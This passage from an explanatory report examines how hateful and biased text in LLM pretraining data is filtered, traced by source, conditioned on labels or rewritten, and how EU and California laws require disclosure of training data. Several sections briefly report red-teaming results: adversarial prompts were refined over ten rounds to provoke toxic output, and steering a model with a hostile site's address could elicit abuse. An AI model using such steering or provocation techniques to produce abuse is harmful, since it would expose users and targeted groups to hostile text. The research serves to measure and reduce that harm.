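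| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
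| Quality, modelled on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

They conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers always remove women more often than men. That is clearly true of C4's word list and two of the classifiers, but the difference is negligible with Perspective API. Quality filters remove men more often than women.

Sexual content explains part of the pattern. The most frequently deleted occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the most common occupations before filtering. Removing those pages may be reasonable, but it also removes more mentions of women than of men.

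The choice of filter matters because different filters flag different text. C4's list mostly caught sexual words. The Hatebase list is supposed to catch hate speech, but one of its five most frequent matches was "married to". The classifiers also differed, with profanity-check flagging only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did.

The study covers only people famous enough to have a Wikipedia page. It doesn't show how often the filters delete posts by ordinary women or sentences about an entire people.

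#### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues published a broader audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They tested four filters (C4's word list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and a detector based on HateBERT) and three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers while people use a chatbot.

Sentences mentioning transgender people were flagged more often than those mentioning cisgender people by C4's list and all three guardrails:

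| System | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The same four systems also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The Hatebase list flagged sentences mentioning transgender people less often, at 3.5% against 5.7%, because it doesn't contain the relevant vocabulary. So among the filters, only one other word list gives clear evidence of flagging transgender people excessively.

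The percentages are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. They don't measure how often C4's list would delete an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. This selection could also exaggerate the gap. If the other filters seldom flag sentences about transgender people, C4's list will account for more of the flagged ones even if it flags sentences about both groups at the same rate. Two of the guardrails often give the same result as C4's list, so the same problem could affect their percentages.

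The filters also missed hate speech. Among about 257,000 sentences that passed all four, MD-Judge classified 2,948 as toxic or as harmful portrayals of people. Some of these may be false alarms, since guardrails like MD-Judge also make many mistakes.

Two linguistics students working as interns then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are likely to be borderline cases, so these percentages can't be read as error rates for a normal corpus. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was only moderate, at 0.46 where 1 is perfect. The researchers describe the exercise as a first pass and say that two annotators can't represent how different cultures and groups judge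 harm.

Better classifiers may not settle which sentences to remove. For example, one sentence in the audit accuses the Democratic Party of letting "massive numbers of foreigners into the country" to gain voters. All three guardrails flagged it, but none of the filters did. The audit lists it among the sentences to keep because deleting it would remove a political viewpoint. It contains no slur but associates immigrants with a plot. A filter strict enough to remove that association would also remove a lot of ordinary political argument.

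### Choosing sources instead

Developers can also avoid some hateful text by choosing their data sources. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a mainly Dutch collection, excludes Reddit and general web crawls and consists mostly of moderated or curated material. Its developers hope this will reduce harmful bias.

Dodge and colleagues found that associations differ between sources. They tested a question-answering model whose pretraining used C4. Across 294,000 questions, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver, the model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's New York Times articles, at 4.5 percentage points, and there was none in its Al Jazeera articles.

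This is only a correlation, but the gap exists in a corpus that Google had already filtered with a word list. Choosing different newspapers might change the gap more than deleting more obscenities would.

Removing a whole source can make a model perform worse, though. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports that removing Common Crawl from the Pile made the model's question answering 4.8% worse, the largest loss from removing any source, and reduced toxic output by only 2.1%. Removing Wikipedia increased toxic output by 4.2%, perhaps because its neutral text had diluted the rest.

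### Filtering the 500 mentions

The earlier example of a small minority shows how a filter's successes and mistakes combine. A hateful group wrote 200 of the 500 sentences that name the minority, and all 200 are hostile. Another 30 hostile sentences are among the remaining 300.

| Filter | Group's mentions left | Other mentions left | Hostile mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 300 | 230 of 500 (46%) |
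| Removes 80% of the group's mentions and no others | 40 | 300 | 70 of 340 (21%) |
| Also removes 30% of the others at random | 40 | 210 | 61 of 250 (24%) |
| Removes 30% of the group's mentions and 40% of the others | 140 | 180 | 158 of 320 (49%) |

The first filter misses a fifth of the hateful posts but still cuts the hostile share by more than half. The association falls from 2.2 bits of PMI to about 1. The mistakes in the third row reverse only a little of that improvement, but the corpus now mentions the minority half as often as before.

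Fewer mentions make the association less stable. If 50 new hostile posts reached the corpus in the third row, the hostile share would rise from 24% to 37%. With 500 mentions and the same starting share, it would rise only to 31%. The model would also have less text for learning other things about these people, such as their history or cooking.

The last row shows what might happen if a developer used a word list to filter out posts from a hateful group that writes politely. The list would miss most of the group's posts but delete many harmless posts by other people, perhaps because members of the minority the group targets write in a dialect that the list penalises. The corpus as a whole could become less toxic while its negative association with that minority became stronger.

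The hostile share falls only when the filter deletes the group's mentions at a higher rate than the others. A developer could check this before training by having people label a few hundred mentions of a minority and running the filter on them. Stranisci and Hardmeier found little work of this kind, although Dolma's developers did test their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English.

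## What can be gained by recording where each text came from?

If developers record which community each text came from, they can find a hateful group's politely worded posts, which toxicity filters often miss. The record doesn't change a model by itself, but developers can also use sources and labels during training. In experiments with small models, this greatly reduced toxic output, though the researchers didn't measure whether it reduced bias against particular groups. The EU and California now require summaries of training data, but neither requires them to identify a hateful forum on Reddit or a private Facebook group.

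### One post and its record

Suppose a crawler copies this invented Reddit post: "Another family of them has moved in by the canal. Keep your kids indoors." On a forum about urban foxes, it is a slightly nervous remark about wildlife, but on a forum devoted to hostility towards Roma people, it presents a Roma family as a danger to children. A toxicity classifier that scores only the text has to give it the same score in both cases, probably a low one.

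A useful record for the second post might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Platform and community | Reddit, an anti-Roma forum | Explains who "them" refers to, and lets a developer find the forum's other posts |
| Dates | Posted in March 2019, copied in June 2019 | Shows which rules and settings applied at the time |
| Audience | Public | Lets a developer leave out posts from private groups |
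| Terms of collection | Crawled, no licence | Shows whether anyone gave permission, and for what |
| Later status | Reddit banned the forum in 2020 | Lets a developer leave the post out of the next corpus |
| Filters | Passed a word list, toxicity score 0.04 | Shows which filters missed it |

A developer who keeps only the text can't recover any of this from its 14 words. Searching the web for the sentence won't help much if Reddit has removed the forum.

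Some entries can change after the crawler's visit, so a developer has to check a post's status again before each new training run. The date is especially important for a Facebook group that has gone from private to public, because its older posts remain closed to outsiders. A record can also be misleading, for example when a member copies a post from a private group onto a public blog and the crawler records the blog's address and marks the post as public.

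Keeping records also creates a privacy risk. A record doesn't need the author's name, but the exact address of a post often leads to its author. A developer could replace the address with a code for the community, and store the list of which code belongs to which community separately.

### Datasheets and what audits have found

The best-known form of documentation is the datasheet, which a dataset's creators write to accompany it. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues set out seven groups of questions: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what people should use it for, how they will distribute it, and who will maintain it. They recommend reading the questions before collecting data, and warn against treating them as a checklist.

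*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists several questions that apply only to data about people, including whether a dataset's creators got the data from the people themselves or through third parties, and whether those people knew. For posts scraped from a forum, the answers would usually be "third parties" and "no".

*Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023) adapts this approach to data from online platforms. It provides a diagram of the research process, a list of questions, a manual and a worked example for the dataset "Call me sexist, but...".

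Datasheets describe a whole dataset, though, and a single sheet can't adequately describe the 15.7 million websites in C4. It might accurately list Reddit posts as a source without distinguishing the fox forum from the anti-Roma one. The "data safety report card" that Maini and colleagues propose has the same limitation. It shows how a sample of pages scored for safety and how often harmful phrases from 14 categories occur per million tokens. Outsiders could use it to estimate how much hateful text a corpus contains, but not to find out who wrote it.

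Existing records are often missing or wrong. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the history of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections. More than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence on the sites that host them. On Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets, 66% of the licences they checked were in the wrong category of permitted use, often one more permissive than the author had intended.

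The team searched papers, code repositories and dataset pages by hand and reduced the share of datasets without a recorded licence to about 30%. Much of the missing information had therefore been lost as people combined and republished datasets. A note that a post came from a banned forum could get lost the same way.

Mahari and colleagues also point out that most dataset creators assume they own what they publish, but that whether they do depends on where the data came from. A licence on a collection of Reddit posts is therefore weak evidence that the people who wrote the posts agreed to anything.

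Even this careful audit would not separate the two canal posts. It records a text's original source only as broadly as "Wikipedia" or "Reddit", and it dates the text by when the dataset was published, though the text itself may be much older. It covers fine-tuning datasets, not the web crawls that supply most pretraining text. The researchers found that developers were writing fewer datasheets and disclosing less about their sources, partly because modern datasets are so large and partly because of copyright lawsuits. Developers have also been disclosing less about their filters.

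### What a developer can do with the record

If developers record where each text came from, they can later remove texts by source. When Reddit bans a forum, for example, a developer with records can remove every post that came from it, including the polite ones, while a developer without records has to guess from the wording. Keeping records doesn't change the model that results from training on the same texts in the same way. Posts are also hard to take out of a model that has already learned from them, so removal mostly benefits the next model.

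Removing the forum's posts entirely isn't always the best choice. A developer could keep them out of a chatbot's pretraining data but give them to human annotators as examples for a hate-speech detector. To separate the posts by source, the developer needs a record of where each text came from.

Records also let researchers run the missing experiments, because they can't train a model without a hateful group's posts unless they know which posts those are. And records would let outsiders check companies' promises. For example, Meta says it doesn't train its generative models on non-public posts. An independent auditor could verify this if Meta's records included the audience of each post.

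### Putting the source in front of the text

A developer can go further and show the record to the model. The simplest version is metadata conditioning, which Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. The procedure has three steps:

1. For the first 90% of pretraining, put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The model uses the name as context, but the training penalty counts only errors in the document itself.
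2. For the last 10%, train on documents without the names, so that the model also works without them.
3. When using the model, optionally put a website's name before the prompt to steer the output towards that kind of source.

The second step is essential. Without it, a model trained with the names averaged 50.3 across ten standard tests when the researchers left the names out of the tests, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. Adding the second step raised the average to 56.7 with 160 billion tokens of training, while an ordinary model needed 240 billion to reach that score. The main model had 1.6 billion parameters, and the researchers found gains for models of up to 8 billion.

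Researchers generated 4,096 texts from each model and scored their toxicity with Detoxify. When prompted with Wikipedia's address, the model trained with source addresses produced text several times less toxic than the ordinary model did without an address. The address also reduced the ordinary model's toxicity, but by less.

Steering can also make a model worse. On a commonsense test, the model answered 60.9% of questions correctly when given the address of a trivia website, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan's message boards. Gao and colleagues didn't report how toxic the model was with 4chan's address, but anyone who can choose the address could presumably steer the model towards abuse.

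In the earlier example of a small minority, all of the hateful group's 200 sentences about the minority are hostile, compared with 10% of the other 300. A model trained with the source of each text can learn these two rates separately. A developer could then avoid the association by putting an ordinary newspaper's address in front of the prompt, so that the model predicts hostility 10% of the time. The method's main weakness is that the model still learns the association. The final stage of training removes the addresses, and for a prompt that contains only the minority's name, the best prediction is again 46%.

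A model might even learn more if its training data includes the source of each text. The canal post doesn't name the Roma, so a model can learn little about them from the text alone. If a forum's name made the target clear, the model could connect the post to the Roma.

Most of the experiments also used addresses that were too coarse for this purpose. Every forum on Reddit had the same label, www.reddit.com, which accounted for 0.063% of the documents. Full addresses, which on Reddit normally include the forum's name, worked about as well in the standard tests (56.8), so more detail doesn't have to harm the model. The labels don't have to be readable either. When the researchers replaced each website's name with a random code, the score stayed at 56.7, which suggests that the labels help mainly by showing which documents share a source.

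Later studies differ somewhat on which information speeds up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that only web addresses helped, not quality scores or broad topic labels. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores also help if they are fine-grained enough, but that combining them with addresses adds nothing. Both results favour detailed labels over broad ones.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a more worrying result from experiments with artificial languages, which let the researchers control everything about the source. Models trained with source labels did better when the prompt was long enough for them to work out what kind of text it was, but worse when it was too short. Many posts and chatbot questions are short, so if the result holds for real language, labels could make a model worse at judging a brief comment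 of unknown origin.

Gao and colleagues used only English text, ran each experiment once, and didn't study what happens after post-training. They also measured toxicity in general, so a Wikipedia-style sentence that politely demeans a minority would have counted as a success.

### Marking sentences as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labelled text by its content instead of its source. They used Detoxify to score the toxicity of every sentence in a training corpus of 3.32 billion tokens. They put a marker meaning "good" before sentences with low toxicity and one meaning "bad" before the rest, and kept both kinds in the corpus. When they used the trained model, they prompted it with the "good" marker.

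This method, called conditional training, works because an ordinary model learns a mixture of the two kinds of text:

P(x) = P(good) × P(x | good) + P(bad) × P(x | bad)

P(x | good) is the probability of a sentence x among the sentences marked "good". The markers let the model learn this distribution separately from the one for "bad" sentences, and the developer then uses only the "good" one. The model can still learn grammar and facts from the "bad" sentences, which a filter would have removed.

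Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of the model's output by 92%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model was also slightly better than an ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering was the next-best method overall, but its output was more toxic and less similar to GPT-3's. The researchers used similarity to GPT-3's output as a rough measure of quality.

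When Korbak and colleagues trained a model normally and introduced the markers only for the second half or the last 10% of the data, its output was clearly more toxic than when they used the markers throughout. This supports the view that separating hostile text from the start is easier than suppressing it later.

The researchers also had another language model write prompts designed to provoke offensive replies, building on the most successful ones for ten rounds. The conditionally trained model was still up to ten times less toxic than the ordinary one. But its toxicity rose with each round and hadn't levelled off by the end, so a persistent user could probably have made it more toxic.

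These results all come from a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Google has used similar markers on part of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, a much larger model, which still wrote a great deal of abuse when Dutta and colleagues pressed it to. But their test doesn't show how well the markers worked, because it didn't include a version of PaLM 2 without them.

Detoxify both marked the training sentences and scored the output, so the experiment couldn't detect hostility that Detoxify misses. The method may also teach the model the classifier's mistakes. For example, if the classifier marks harmless sentences about gay people as "bad", the model learns that good text seldom mentions gay people.

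A record of each text's source could help here. Of the 500 sentences about the minority, 230 are hostile. Suppose a toxicity classifier recognises only the 90 rudest and makes no other mistakes. The sentences marked "good" would then include 140 hostile ones out of 410, or 34%. If the developer instead marked everything from the hateful group's forum as "bad", 30 of the remaining 300 would be hostile, or 10%. A real forum would also contain harmless conversation that would be wrongly marked "bad", but this matters less than removing it would, because the model still trains on it. Korbak and colleagues didn't test markers based on the source.

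### Rewriting and tagging harmful pages

Besides testing their whole package of treatments, Maini and colleagues measured what most of them contribute. A page's safety score, from 0 (safest) to 5, determined what happened to it:

- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks.
- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why.
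- A language model then turned those conversations into short moral lessons in the style of an educational website.
- A special tag, inserted at random points amounting to 5% of a passage's length, warned the model that the text might be unsafe.

The tag can also be used to steer the model's output. While the model writes, a program considers several possible continuations and checks how likely the model is to produce the tag after each one. It discards the half where the tag is most likely and chooses the most natural text from the rest.

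The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded as the researchers added each treatment. They measured this after fine-tuning every model on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
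| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus tags and steering | 8.4% |

The most surprising result is in the second row, where keeping only the safest pages made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model has to be trained on unsafe material to learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, and it resembles the finding that a model trained partly on 4chan was easier to detoxify. But the smaller corpus may also have been less varied, which could have affected the result, and the researchers did not include a control that removed the same number of pages at random.

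Like Korbak and colleagues' markers, the tag worked better when training included it early. When the researchers introduced it only in fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded, almost four times as many as when they used it throughout pretraining.

Safer training could make a model refuse too much. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its test of 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects found none. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) suggests a different limit, since pretraining on rewritten text alone made a model safer but didn't improve the overall quality of its writing.

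None of these figures measures bias. Rewriting might reduce it, because Maini and colleagues asked for an explanation of why a text is harmful, while Trhlik and colleagues had asked for polite versions with the same meaning. But a page that explains a lynching to a child still mentions Black people alongside violence, so a model could learn that connection from the rewritten page too. Finding out would require testing how the model treats different groups.

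### What the law requires developers to publish

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline". The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2, 2027, which Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content* lists as the date the template fully applies.

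OpenAI completed its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) on July 29, a few days before enforcement began. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on September 2 and also covers later releases of that model, so outsiders can't necessarily tell from these documents what changed between versions.

For scraped data, the European Commission requires developers to list the largest tenth of the web domains they used, measured by the amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. These lists would reveal some hateful sites. If a large company trained a model only on C4, its list would have about 1.6 million entries, including Stormfront in 27,505th place. But the lists name only domains, so an anti-Roma forum on Reddit would appear only as "reddit.com".

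#### California

California's AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that developers of generative AI must address 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, when the developer collected them, and whether and why it cleaned them. The law doesn't require developers to list websites or communities.

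California's AB 2013 applies to more than the largest companies. Goodwin (2026) notes that it seems to cover businesses that substantially modify someone else's model, and fine-tuning counts as training under the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. A company that fine-tuned an open model on forum posts and offered the resulting chatbot to Californians would therefore have to publish a summary of its training data.

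PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in broad terms, without details of particular datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Readers can't tell from that description whether the data included text from Stormfront.

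Courts could still strike down AB 2013, which xAI has sued to block. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. California replied that the summaries the law requires help people judge where a system's biases may come from. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal of that decision on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI, so developers still have to comply.

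#### What the summaries would reveal about groups

| Question | EU summary | California summary |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer scrape a dedicated hate site? | Yes, if the site is large enough for the list | Only if the developer chooses to name it |
| Did it use a hateful forum on Reddit? | Only that it used Reddit | Possibly only that it used public data |
| Did it use posts from private groups? | Which of its services supplied user data, but not which groups | Whether the data includes personal information |
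| What did it filter out? | A general description of how it removed illegal content | Whether and why it cleaned the data |

The EU's question about filtering covers only illegal content, and a lot of hateful text is legal, so a developer could answer it fully without mentioning stereotypes or slurs.

Both laws also leave out many of the systems that decide what people see online. A recommender that learns from group memberships is neither a general-purpose model nor generative AI, and neither is a classifier that only labels posts. California separately exempts systems that only protect security and integrity. If a classifier is built from a large language model, that model may need a training-data summary, but the platform doesn't have to disclose which groups' posts it used to train the classifier.
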